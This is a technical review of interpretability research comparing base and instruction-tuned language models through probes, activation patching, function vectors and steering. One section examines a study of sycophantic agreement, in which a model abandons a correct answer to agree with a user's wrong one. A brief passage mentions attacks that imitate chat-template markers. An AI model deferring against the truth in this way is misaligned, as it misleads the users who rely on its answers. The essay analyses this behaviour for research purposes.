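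The unchanged peak is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that tuning hardly moved the best probe layer for sentences with "told" and "promised". Neither study suggests that tuning makes the correct answer readable at a later layer in the text's own tokens.

Waldis and colleagues take their result as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that training after the base stage mostly changes how a model expresses what it has encoded. But matching accuracy curves don't show that the base and tuned models encode a text in the same way. Each probe is trained on its own model, so accuracy could stay the same even if tuning moved the verdict to a different direction in the residual stream. Probes trained on a base model usually work on the tuned one, which is better evidence that the encoding is similar.

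Averaging over the sample tokens can also hide changes. The sentence "The patient care for Adam" becomes ungrammatical only at "care". The vectors at "The" and "patient" can't reflect the error, because those positions can't attend to later tokens. A change at "care", where the model can first judge the sentence ungrammatical, would therefore shrink when averaged with the others.

In the earliest layers, the average is close to a list of the words in the text, which is the same whatever the instruction. If the probe gets much of its accuracy from individual words, its scores will be stable simply because those words stay the same. Waldis and colleagues checked their probes against control tasks and against more complex probes. These checks make overfitting unlikely, but they don't rule out a probe that relies on vocabulary.

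### Does the probe see the answer?

The output tokens raise a more serious problem. Waldis and colleagues average over the output tokens, but each reply in these tasks is a single token. They don't say whether they use the vector at the emitted "yes" or "no" or the one at the preceding position, where the model predicts that word. If they use the emitted word, the residual stream starts from that word's own vector, so a probe could read the model's answer even at the first layer.

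Suppose the probed vector contained only the word the model emitted. The probe would learn that "yes" usually goes with an acceptable text, and it would be right exactly as often as the model. If the base model got 55% of its replies right and the tuned model 70% (invented numbers), the probe would also score 55% and 70%. The 15-point gain would make it look as if tuning had added information about the task to the output tokens, although the vector contained only the model's answer.

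Several results look as if the output-token probe is reading the answer token itself. Its predictions match the model's behaviour best in the early layers, and the match declines in later layers. We would expect the opposite if the probe were reading the token before the answer, because that token, the last in the prompt, is the same for every text, and in the first few layers attention has had little opportunity to bring in anything that differs between texts. The output-token probes at different layers also agree with one another much more than the sample-token probes do, as they would if they were all reading the same word. In the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the output-token curve is nearly flat across the layers.

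On their project page, Waldis and colleagues report a match of up to 60% for output tokens and up to 35% for sample tokens. These figures are hard to interpret. Two random series of "yes" and "no" would match half the time, so the figures can't be simple rates of agreement between valid answers.

In the larger models, however, the accuracy of the output-token probe keeps rising up to the middle layers, so the vector must gain information that the emitted word alone doesn't provide.

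Waldis and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the instruction with an unrelated one, asking whether the text contains the letter "a" a certain number of times. The probes still had to predict the original judgment. Their accuracy fell by 10.0 points at the output tokens and by 2.0 at the sample tokens. We would expect a larger drop at the output tokens if the probes there had been relying on the emitted word, since that word now answers a different question. But the drop fits the researchers' own explanation equally well, because the instruction may determine which information reaches the reply.

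Another of their tests could have helped decide between the two explanations. They told the model to reverse its labels for a random selection of texts. If the model complies, the word it outputs no longer reveals by itself how it classified the text. But the paper contradicts itself about the result. The text reports only a minor effect on the information in the output tokens, while the figure caption calls the effect substantial.

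We can avoid the problem by probing the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Du and colleagues did this when they probed for true statements in the base and instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over six datasets, the base model's own probe scored 89.6% and the tuned model's scored 92.7%. Tuning therefore made the verdict easier to read just before the model answers, but only by about 3 points, and accuracy fell on two of the six datasets. Du and colleagues' prompts also included solved examples, which showed the base model what to do. The gain that Waldis and colleagues found at the output tokens might shrink to a similar size if they probed one position earlier and gave the base models examples.

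### Hiding the instruction

To test whether the instruction causes any of these differences, which correlations can't show, Waldis and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to it. The share of correct replies fell by 58.0 points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the sample tokens and 3.0 at the output tokens. They conclude that instructions mainly control how a model expresses what it has encoded.

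The 58-point drop is weak evidence for that. When the instruction comes first, blocking reduces correct replies from 66% to about 8%, while guessing between "yes" and "no" would give around 50%. If the "yes" and "no" replies that remained were right at least half the time, they made up at most 16% of all replies, and the rest were neither "yes" nor "no".

This is unsurprising because the instruction includes the request to answer only with "yes" or "no". A model that can't attend to the instruction has no information about whether a judgment is wanted or what form it should take. Waldis and colleagues therefore treat the 58-point loss as an upper bound on the effect of hiding the task itself. Scoring answers by comparing the logits of "yes" and "no" would remove most of the formatting effect. Guessing would then score about 50%, so the loss would be around 16 points at most. Blocking only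 the task description, while leaving the request for "yes" or "no" visible, would also help separate the effect of hiding the task from that of hiding the answer format.

The 3.0-point loss is more informative. After blocking, few of the emitted words can have been answers, so the probe could hardly rely on them, yet it lost little accuracy. This counts against the idea that the output tokens contain little besides the emitted answer, unless the words that replaced "yes" and "no" also depended on whether the text was acceptable. Some of the verdict seems to reach the reply even when the model has no access to the question. However, the loss is proportionally larger than it looks, because chance accuracy is about 50%.

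The same number fits poorly with the claim that information in the output tokens tracks behaviour. The two correlate at 0.62 across models, tasks and prompts, but when blocking ruins the replies, the information at the output tokens stays almost intact. The verdict can still be read there, but the model no longer turns it into an answer. This supports the view that the instruction filters information the model has already encoded, though the filter would have to act mostly on how the model uses that information at the output tokens, rather than on how much of it arrives there.

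In a milder test, Waldis and colleagues stopped only the sample tokens from attending to the instruction. The share of correct replies fell by 4.0 points on average, and the accuracy of the sample-token probe again fell by 0.8 points. The effect varied widely between tasks. On BLiMP, the share of correct replies fell by 13.0 points and the accuracy of the output-token probe fell by 4 to 7 points. Almost nothing changed on oLMpics and EWOK, and on ToM the share of correct replies rose by 6.0 points.

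Placing the text before the instruction also keeps the instruction from reaching the text, but without any intervention on the model. On BLiMP, this order is only slightly worse than the usual one. Much of the 13-point drop on BLiMP may therefore come from disturbing a model that normally has this connection, rather than from a need for the instruction to reach the text in grammar tasks.

The blocking results are averaged across models, without separating base models from tuned ones. Waldis and colleagues compared base and tuned models using only the probes and the replies, so it remains open whether tuning makes a model depend more on attention to the instruction.

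### A second comparison, with toxic text

*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same first author, compared base and tuned models at both kinds of position, using toxicity instead of yes/no judgments. The researchers gave pairs of models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families about 22,000 sentence openings to continue, some of them toxic. They used the Perspective API, a widely used automatic classifier, to score the toxicity of each prompt and of 25 continuations per prompt. For toxic prompts, the most toxic of the 25 continuations scored 0.62 on average in the base models and 0.33 in the tuned ones.

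They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from activations averaged over the prompt or the continuation. The table shows the best correlations between predicted and actual toxicity in six base models, and the last column gives the direction of the change with tuning.

| Tokens probed | Toxicity predicted | Best score, base models | With tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | of the prompt | 0.83 | rises |
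| Continuation | of the prompt | 0.73 | rises more clearly |
| Continuation | of the continuation | 0.72 | falls |
| Prompt | of the worst continuation | 0.67 | falls more clearly |

Base and tuned models encode toxicity similarly in the lower layers and differ mainly in the upper layers. The first two rows agree reasonably well with the study of yes/no judgments. Tuning makes a property of the text somewhat more readable in the upper layers at the prompt, and has a clearer effect at the tokens the model writes.

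But the second row has a similar problem, because the probed tokens again include the model's own words. Tuned models often reply with phrases like "as a helpful assistant". If they do so mostly when the prompt is toxic, a probe could identify toxic prompts from those phrases alone. This can't happen in the first row, because both models are given the same prompt and the probe uses none of the reply.

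The two drops in correlation may be partly statistical. Tuned models write little toxic text, so the toxicity a probe has to predict varies less, and less variation tends to lower a correlation. The last row would otherwise be the most interesting, because it concerns whether a model's activations at the prompt predict what it will write.

Tuning can also reduce the information that probes can read. When Waldis, Gautam and colleagues examined models preference-trained specifically against toxicity, the probes lost substantial accuracy in the upper layers, even for properties unrelated to toxicity, such as input length.

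### The end of each option

Averages over a whole text can't show where in the text the information is. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked at individual token positions in multiple-choice questions. They used two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and no base models.

Each prompt lists four options, one per line, and ends with "Answer: (", so that the next token is a letter. The newline after an option is the first position that can attend to both the question and the complete option. Wong and colleagues trained a probe at these newlines to tell whether the preceding option was correct, using 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset. The probe is weak in the early layers, improves through the middle layers and stays strong through the last layer.

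They then applied the probe, without retraining, to a much simpler task that states an object's colour and then asks for that colour. The probe picked the right option every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and layers 20 to 35 of Qwen. A probe trained on the colour task might have learned to detect repeated words, because the correct option is the only one that appears in the question. Training on the science questions makes this less likely, but the transfer could be explained equally well by a signal that an option is correct or by a more general signal that it fits the question.

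The letter becomes readable later than the option. Wong and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to predict the winning option, either at the newline after the last option or in the closing "Answer: (". In ordinary prompts the first option is always A, so a probe could be detecting either the option's position or its letter. To separate the two, they shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, so the first option might be labelled C.

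At the final newline, the probe could still decode the winning option's position in the middle layers, but it could no longer decode the letter at any layer. At the closing "Answer: (", it could decode the letter in the late layers, but it could no longer decode the position near the output. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first pick an option and then look up its letter.

A probe at the reply alone would miss the first of these steps, choosing the option. If tuning made the lookup of the letter later or more reliable, the probe would register a change even if the model still chose the option at the same place as before. The same problem affects results like those of Kim and colleagues, who recorded the layer at which the top-ranked answer letter stops changing. The model may have picked the option well before that layer.

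Wong and colleagues describe the target of the first probe both as the correct option and as the option the model will choose. These are mostly the same on easy questions but would differ more often on harder ones, as they did in the follow-up by Han and colleagues.

This design would suit a comparison between base and tuned models. The prompts are plain text that ends mid-line, which a base model can continue naturally, so neither model would need a chat template.

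### When the instruction has been read

Information about the task has to move from the instruction to the position where the model answers. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, traced this movement with activation patching in three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They did not test base models.

Pola and Balasubramanian used pairs of prompts that differ in a single keyword. In one task, the prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and then asks for the value of either "glyph" or "fruit", so the answer is either "sigma" or "orange". Another task asks which person wanted to go to a given place, and a third asks for the first or last letter of a word. They patched the residual stream at the keyword from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and counted how often the answer changed to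 the first prompt's answer.

Patching in the early layers usually flips the answer, but after a certain layer, which differs between tasks and models, it almost never does. The researchers call this layer the onset and say it is where a model finishes processing the instruction and starts carrying it out. As a control, they patched tokens that are identical in both prompts, and this never changed an answer.

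I think "onset" is a slightly misleading name. A patch at the keyword can affect the answer only if attention heads in higher layers still copy information from that position. The patch therefore stops working at the layer by which later positions have received the information they need from the keyword. The model may have started to carry out the instruction at those positions well before that layer. The researchers also locate the onset by fitting a step to the curve, which always returns a layer, even where the decline is gradual.

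The onset hardly moves when the task gets longer. Pola and Balasubramanian combined pairs of tasks, for example looking up a value and then giving its first letter. The keyword stopped mattering at about the same layer as in the single tasks. This is unsurprising if the onset marks the start of the computation, since the extra step could come after it, and even less surprising if it marks the end of reading, since there is still only one keyword to read.

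In the 8B model, patching the last token before the answer had almost no effect before the onset and began to work only some layers after it. In the layers between, neither the keyword nor the last token determines the answer by itself, so the information must be at other positions, such as the words "Final answer only: one word", or in several places at once.

Even at its best, the patch at the last token flips fewer answers than the patch at the keyword. This is odd because a patch at the answer position should always work at the top layer. Perhaps the patched position wasn't quite the one that produces the answer, or some answers were longer than one token.

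The sharp decline at the keyword is another reason to be cautious about the late shift that Lu and colleagues reported. They also patched tokens inside the prompt, but in the tuned Qwen3-0.6B their patches worked best at layer 26 of 28. Pola and Balasubramanian found no late effect like this in any of their tasks. The two studies used different models and kinds of token, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But if tuned models usually stop using information from the prompt's content words well before the final layers, an effect two layers from the end would be unusual.

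### Template markers and the last prompt token

In an instruction-tuned model, the last token of the prompt is normally a chat-template marker, which complicates any comparison with a base model at that position. Tuning gives these markers their influence. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), a study of attacks that imitate a chat template, tuning shifted every model pair towards favouring text with the template's own reserved marker, and no base model preferred such text. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B answered chat-formatted prompts with gibberish.

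For these reasons, a probe at the last prompt token is most useful when both models get a plain prompt that makes the task clear, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues. Even then, the probe shows only that information can be read there. To find out whether the changes at the sample tokens affect the answer, one would have to swap them between the models.

*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes a method close to this. When a model generates a new token, its attention heads use stored vectors, called keys and values, from all the earlier positions. The method replaces these vectors with those that another version of the model computed for the same text, and leaves everything at the current position unchanged. The two versions are the same model with and without a LoRA adapter, so they share a tokenizer and a chat template.

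For the yes/no judgments, one could give a tuned model the base model's keys and values for only the tokens of the sample text. If its answers stayed as accurate, the changes that tuning makes at those tokens would be unimportant for the task, as Waldis and colleagues' account predicts. A clear drop in accuracy would mean that tuning had changed something there that the model uses and that the averaged probes had missed.

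## Does instruction tuning move the attention heads that represent the task?

Instruction tuning seems to let a model recognise an instruction with attention heads in earlier layers. In base models, the heads that matter only for instructions are on average several layers later than those that matter for worked examples, but in tuned models the two groups are at almost the same depth. Tuning changes which heads have the most influence, while each head stays in its layer. The heads that retrieve an answer hardly changed in the one pair of base and tuned models where researchers compared them.

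Probes can show where task information is readable in a model, but comparing the attention heads that move it there is a more direct way to check whether instruction tuning changes how the model takes in a request.

### How to build a function vector

Suppose a prompt lists "Japan: Tokyo", "Chile: Santiago" and "France: Paris", and ends with "Egypt:". The model answers "Cairo" even though the prompt doesn't mention capitals. In 2024, Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry much of the model's representation of such a task. The outputs of these heads add up to a vector, which they called a function vector, that makes the model do the task without the examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, build this vector in four steps.

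First, they run the model on 100 task prompts that it answers correctly and average the output of each head $j$ at the last token to get $\bar{a}_j$. The countries differ from prompt to prompt, so the average should keep what the prompts share (the task) and lose most of what is specific to Egypt or France.

Second, they need prompts that look similar but carry no information about the task. They shuffle the answers, so that Japan goes with Santiago and Chile with Paris. The model now does badly. For each head, they replace its output with $\bar{a}_j$ and measure how much the probability of the correct answer's first token rises:

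$$\mathrm{score}(j) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled},\ a_j := \bar{a}_j) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled})$$

If "Cairo" has a probability of 0.05 after the shuffled examples and 0.08 once one head's output is replaced, that head scores 0.03.

Third, they average the scores over tasks and keep the 20 best heads. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' mean outputs on that task:

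$$v_t = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } 20} \bar{a}^{\,t}_j$$

They use the same 20 heads for every task, and only the averages differ. Finally, they add $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way up the network (after layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B) and check whether the model now does the task.

They add the vector at a different layer from the one where the model normally has this information. Some of the 20 heads can be above the insertion layer, in which case the intervention supplies their output earlier than usual. So if a vector works at layer 11, that shows the layers above can use it, but the depth of the heads is better evidence of when the model recognises the task by itself.

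### Vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to prompts that state the task, such as "Map country names to their capitals", followed by a country. For each of 50 simple tasks, they had Llama 3.1 405B infer the task from examples and write instructions for it, then kept the five instructions that worked best for each model. They replaced the shuffled examples in the uninformative prompts with Wikipedia passages, instructions for other tasks, or random tokens about as probable as the instruction.

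Adding an instruction vector improves the models' accuracy, but less than giving them a real instruction does. With neither, the models get fewer than 20% of the answers right. The best models get over 50% with the vector, while the tuned 3B and 8B Llamas get 83% and 85% with a real instruction. The vectors are considerably more effective in tuned models than in base ones.

Both models in a pair received the same plain format, with the query after "Q:" and the answer after "A:". Neither model was given a chat template, so the confound that affects the convergence gap doesn't arise here. But the five instructions were chosen separately for each model, and heads were scored only on tasks that the model could do better than chance. A base model and its tuned version may therefore have been scored on somewhat different prompts and tasks.

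The base models also already have much of the ability to follow instructions on one-word tasks like these. With instructions alone, the base Llama 3.1 8B averages 77% and the base OLMo 2 7B 82%. These scores qualify Davidson and colleagues' statement that following instructions requires tuning.

### The change in depth

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples share only 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. The heads that appear only in the instruction list account for the change. In the base models, their average layer is several layers later than that of the example heads, while in the tuned models the two averages are almost the same. Davidson and colleagues report a similar pattern in the other model families they tested.

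The average layer of 13 to 16 heads can shift even if the network changes little. A tiny change in score can move a head from 22nd in the base model to 18th in the tuned one, which puts it in the top 20 and adds its layer to the average. This matters more for instructions than for examples, because the effect of instructions is spread over more heads and the scores around the cut-off are likely to be close. Davidson and colleagues ran each model on each task with a single random seed. Weighting every head's layer by its score would give an average depth that doesn't depend on a cut-off at 20.

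The change also appears in the sizes of the scores. The table shows the average effect of the top heads on the probability of the correct token, in percentage points.

| Heads chosen with | Tested with | 3B base | 3B tuned | 8B base | 8B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Examples | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Instructions | Examples | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
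| Examples | Instructions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The evidence is mixed on whether tuning strengthens the instruction heads specifically. In Llama 3.1 8B, tuning more than doubles their effect and raises that of the example heads by only 7%, but in the 3B model the effects of both kinds double or nearly double. The 8B model's example heads also have twice the effect on instruction prompts after tuning, although they weren't selected for their effect on those prompts. Four of these 20 heads are also on the list of instruction heads, which may explain part of the increase. A tuned model may also be easier to push towards the right answer when an instruction is missing, whichever heads are used.

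The rise in the instruction heads' scores relative to the example heads' isn't general either. In the 8B Llama, the example heads' average score is 4.8 times the instruction heads' in the base model and 2.2 times in the tuned one. In OLMo 2 7B, the ratio instead rises from 2.1 in the base model to 2.7 in the final one. The change in depth is therefore the more consistent finding, though its measure is less robust.

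The layers where the vectors work best also offer a hint. After tuning, the instruction vector and the example vector work best at the same layer, which is layer 11 of 28 in the 3B model and layer 14 of 32 in the 8B model. Before tuning, their best layers differ, but not in a consistent direction. The instruction vector works best at an earlier layer than the example vector in the 3B base model (9 against 13) and at a later layer in the 8B base model (15 against 8).

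### What tuning left alone

The lists of heads have 7 heads in common in the 3B model and 4 in the 8B, both before and after tuning. If tuning had merged the two ways of representing a task, the overlap should have grown.

Tuning also doesn't visibly change how similar the shared heads' outputs are between examples and instructions. Davidson and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the heads' average outputs on the two kinds of prompt, which is higher in later layers. The test covers only the few heads that both kinds of prompt already used, so it can't detect convergence elsewhere. Still, together with the constant overlap, it suggests that tuned models identify a task from instructions at about the same depth as from examples, but mostly with different heads.

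One can also build a vector by choosing heads with instructions and summing their average outputs on examples, or the reverse. Both mixed vectors do worse than a normal one, but in most tests the one with instruction heads does better than the one with example heads. Similarly, the last two rows of the table show that the instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts than the example heads have on instruction prompts. Davidson and colleagues infer that models handle instructions partly with heads that already play a minor role in learning from examples. If so, tuning could build on existing heads, though the experiment compares kinds of prompt and not stages of training.

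Adding both vectors at once generally works better than adding one, possibly because they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice is sometimes about as good, so part of the benefit comes only from the stronger intervention.

### Which training stages matter?

OLMo 2 7B was released as a base model and after each stage of tuning, so Davidson and colleagues could extract vectors from all four versions. Example vectors work in all of them. Instruction vectors are weakest in the base model, improve after supervised tuning and again after preference training, and hardly change after the final reinforcement learning. These results don't show at which stage the heads' average depth changed, because they only measure how well the vectors work.

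Better performance alone doesn't explain the improvement. The base OLMo already scores 82.4% on the instructions used to build the vectors, and the later versions score between 83.2% and 83.9%. Yet a few heads came to represent the task in a form that transfers to a prompt without the instruction. Zhou found that the late layers' dependence on earlier ones in OLMo 2 also grew mainly in these two stages. Both measurements could reflect a single change, but they cover only one family of models and could agree by chance.

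Instruction vectors from tuned models often work in base models too. When Davidson and colleagues added these vectors to the corresponding base models, accuracy rose substantially in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B, nearly matching what the same vectors achieve in the tuned models. In the two Llama 3.2 models, which were both distilled from larger models, the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

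So in three of the five pairs, the upper two thirds of the base model can already carry out the task when given a signal that identifies it. This fits the evidence that the two models largely share coordinates. It also means that, for these tasks, the models differ mainly in recognising the instruction. In the base Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison with the model's own vector is less informative, because layer 11 was a poor place to add that vector.

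### Heads that write the name of the task

The outputs of some other heads translate into words, unlike function vectors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, applied the logit lens to the outputs of single heads. In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, head 25 of layer 16 decodes to "cities" and "towns" when the task is to name a capital, and to "companies" and "firms" when it is to name a product's maker. They call such heads lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a task if, on at least 10% of prompts of one style, its top ten tokens include a word from a list of words that describe the task.

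On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads are the same whether the prompt gives instructions or examples. In the same model, Davidson and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt shared only 4 of 20 function-vector heads. These results are compatible because lexical heads are selected by what they write, and function-vector heads by how much they change the answer. A head that only copies the word "capital" from an instruction would also count as a lexical head, but it couldn't copy the word from a prompt that contains only pairs of countries and cities. The high overlap therefore suggests that most lexical heads do more than copy.

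The lexical heads also affect the model's output. Yang and colleagues averaged these heads' outputs over prompts that state or illustrate the task, then patched the averages into prompts that contain only the query, such as "Japan". This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, and the style of prompt used for the averages made little difference. Averages from a related task, such as naming a currency, did not have this effect. Stronger outputs from the lexical heads also made a separate group of retrieval heads more likely to produce the right answer.

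The rule for picking these heads is lenient. A single matching token on one prompt in ten is enough, and the lists include broad words such as "after" and "following" for the task of naming the next item. Comparing the number of such heads in a base model and a tuned one would therefore depend on the thresholds. The 73% comes from a tuned model, so it can't show whether tuning created the common vocabulary or it was already there. Taken with the results on function vectors, it shows that the phrase "the heads that represent the task" is ambiguous, since two reasonable definitions pick out quite different heads in the same network.

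### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares individual heads before and after tuning. It uses multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong answer, which the model then agrees with. The researchers patch the output of one head at a time, at the last token, from the run without the user's answer into the run with it. They score each head by the share of the model's original preference for the correct letter over the user's letter that the patch restores.

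In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, heads from layer 17 upwards retrieve the answer. They also respond when the researchers leave the opinion out of the prompt and only swap the letters of two options. A second group of heads, below layer 17, matters only when the prompt includes an opinion. Patching the four strongest heads in this second group cuts the rate of agreement with the opinion from 100% to 13.5% on the selected questions.

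The early heads' output is closer to a pointer than to an answer. When the researchers moved an early head's output into a run on an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head's output did. The opinion affects the last position from around layer 12, but the logit lens shows nothing there until layer 17.

The researchers then repeated the patching on the base model. The average effects are for the ten strongest heads of each kind.

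| | Early opinion heads | Late retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect, tuned | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Top ten heads in common | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, tuned on base | 1.33 | 1.01 |

Retrieval is almost identical in the base and instruction-tuned models, even at the level of individual heads. The opinion heads have more than twice the effect in the tuned model, and most of them were already among the strongest in the base model.

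Some of that doubling comes from selection. The ten early heads are the strongest in the tuned model, and heads picked for a high score in one model tend to score lower in the other. But dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the spreads, and across all early heads the effects are about 1.96 times as spread out in the tuned model. For late heads the ratio is 1.05. So selection alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

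Differences between the prompts may explain more. In both models, the prompt states the opinion as "The answer is (B)." and ends with "The answer is (". The base model's plain prompt puts these two phrases next to each other, which makes simple copying easier, while the tuned model's chat template separates them. The score measures the opinion heads' share of the effect, so if copying heads supply more of the effect in the base model, the opinion heads would score lower there without being any weaker. The study shows that the tuned model's opinion heads aren't ordinary copying heads, but this doesn't show how the base model reaches its answer.

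This result comes from a single model pair and concerns opinions rather than tasks. It does match what Davidson and colleagues found for the same pair, the larger of their two Llamas. There too, tuning more than doubled the effect of the heads that respond to what the prompt asks for and left another group of heads nearly unchanged.

### Steering where the lenses read nothing

The pointer in the opinion heads is one case of information that affects an answer before a lens can read it. In the single-author preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looks systematically for such cases in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Nadaf's vectors are simpler than those of Davidson and colleagues and don't involve selecting heads. Each is the residual stream at the last token, averaged over 15 prompts with examples, minus the same average over 15 prompts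 without examples.

For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf adds the vector at many layers and strengths, and counts the task as steerable if the best accuracy exceeds 10%. A task counts as readable if, at some layer, the correct token is among the logit lens's top ten for more than 10% of prompts run without the vector.

| Model | Steerable and readable | Only steerable | Only readable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
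| Llama base | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama tuned | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma base | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma tuned | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral base | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral tuned | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Tuning has no consistent effect on the mismatch. Tasks that are only steerable become rarer in Llama and more common in Gemma and Mistral. There are 4 in the base models and 6 in the tuned ones. One of Llama's four, naming the category a thing belongs to, seems not to qualify, because Nadaf elsewhere reports a steering accuracy of 0.085 for it. Steering improves with tuning in all three families, by an average of 0.21 in Llama, 0.09 in Gemma and 0.07 in Mistral.

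In the most striking case, naming capitals in the base Llama, a vector at layer 4 brings accuracy to 0.880, but the lens never finds the right token in more than 5.6% of prompts. Nadaf repeated the test with a tuned lens, and 13 of the 14 mismatches counted this time remained. This lens is weaker than the usual tuned lens because it can only rescale and shift each coordinate. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, could read the answer in five of the ten cases in the table (two of the four in base models and three of the six in tuned ones).

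The lens score for capitals looks too low, however. The lens does best at the last layer, 32, where it gives the model's own output. A score of 5.6% there means that the model hardly ever has the expected token in its top ten after prompts such as "The capital of France is". That is hard to believe of a model that averages 77% on Davidson and colleagues' tasks when it gets instructions. The scoring may be at fault. The lens is scored on whether the answer's first token comes immediately after the prompt, while a steered reply counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in its first five tokens. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a space in front, so checking for the wrong one would miss correct answers.

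Nadaf's follow-up supports the same conclusion. With the vector added, the lens still detects the right capital at most 7.8% of the time in the base Llama, although the model's replies are mostly right. If this search includes the last layer, as the first one did, the lens misses answers that the model is about to give. In the tuned Mistral, adding a vector for the colours of objects raises the lens's score from 0.012 to 0.918. Nadaf concludes that the vectors work by different mechanisms in different model families, but differences between the families' tokenizers could explain some of this contrast.

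A weaker version of the finding has better support. For the past tense in the tuned Llama, a task where the lens does read the answer, the vector works best at around layer 14 on average, and the answer first becomes readable at layer 24. A vector that means "give the past tense" need not resemble "went" or "sang", and the model still has to apply it to a particular verb. It does this in the layers in between. Each vector also averages over many different words, so it isn't surprising that the vectors decode to almost no correct answers.

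### Can a model recognise the task earlier and settle later?

The tuned models in Zhou's study settle on their output later, which is compatible with recognising the task sooner because these are different steps. Recognising that the prompt asks for a capital doesn't determine which capital is correct. Even once the capital is identified, the reply could open with its name, with "The" or with a heading.

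For one of these sequences, the opinion study gives approximate layers in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where the opinion reaches the last position from layer 12 and the answer appears from layer 17. Zhou measures the late gap over roughly layers 26 to 31 of the same model. If the heads that recognise the task shifted by a few layers, the shift would happen well below that range, and the model could still retrieve the answer at the same layers as before.

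Retrieval of multiple-choice letters seems to stay in the same place after tuning, since nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads are the same before and after and have the same effect. This is evidence against a general delay in finding the answer. It fits poorly with the later patching peak that Lu and colleagues found in a tuned Qwen3-0.6B, though their task and models were different, and the evidence on retrieval heads comes from many more questions. If retrieval also stays in place for other tasks, the later settling must come from what happens to the distribution after retrieval, or from tokens that aren't answers.

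Recognizing the task earlier could even contribute to the prediction settling later. In Zhou's second study, the tuned models' late layers rely on something that the tuned layers below them supply, plausibly a clear signal about the kind of request. The late layers could use this signal to adjust the reply's wording and format, and each adjustment would increase the distance between the middle layers' predictions and the final one.

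One could test this with function vectors by taking the instruction vector from a tuned model, adding it to the base model's state, and passing the result to the tuned model's late layers. If those layers then favoured the tuned model's token nearly as strongly as they do on the tuned model's own state, information about the task would be what the base model's state lacked. The control would be a vector of the same length for a different task. Existing vectors cover tasks with one-word answers, but most of Zhou's main prompts are conversational or ask for a format, so the experiment would first need vectors for instructions such as "answer in three sentences".
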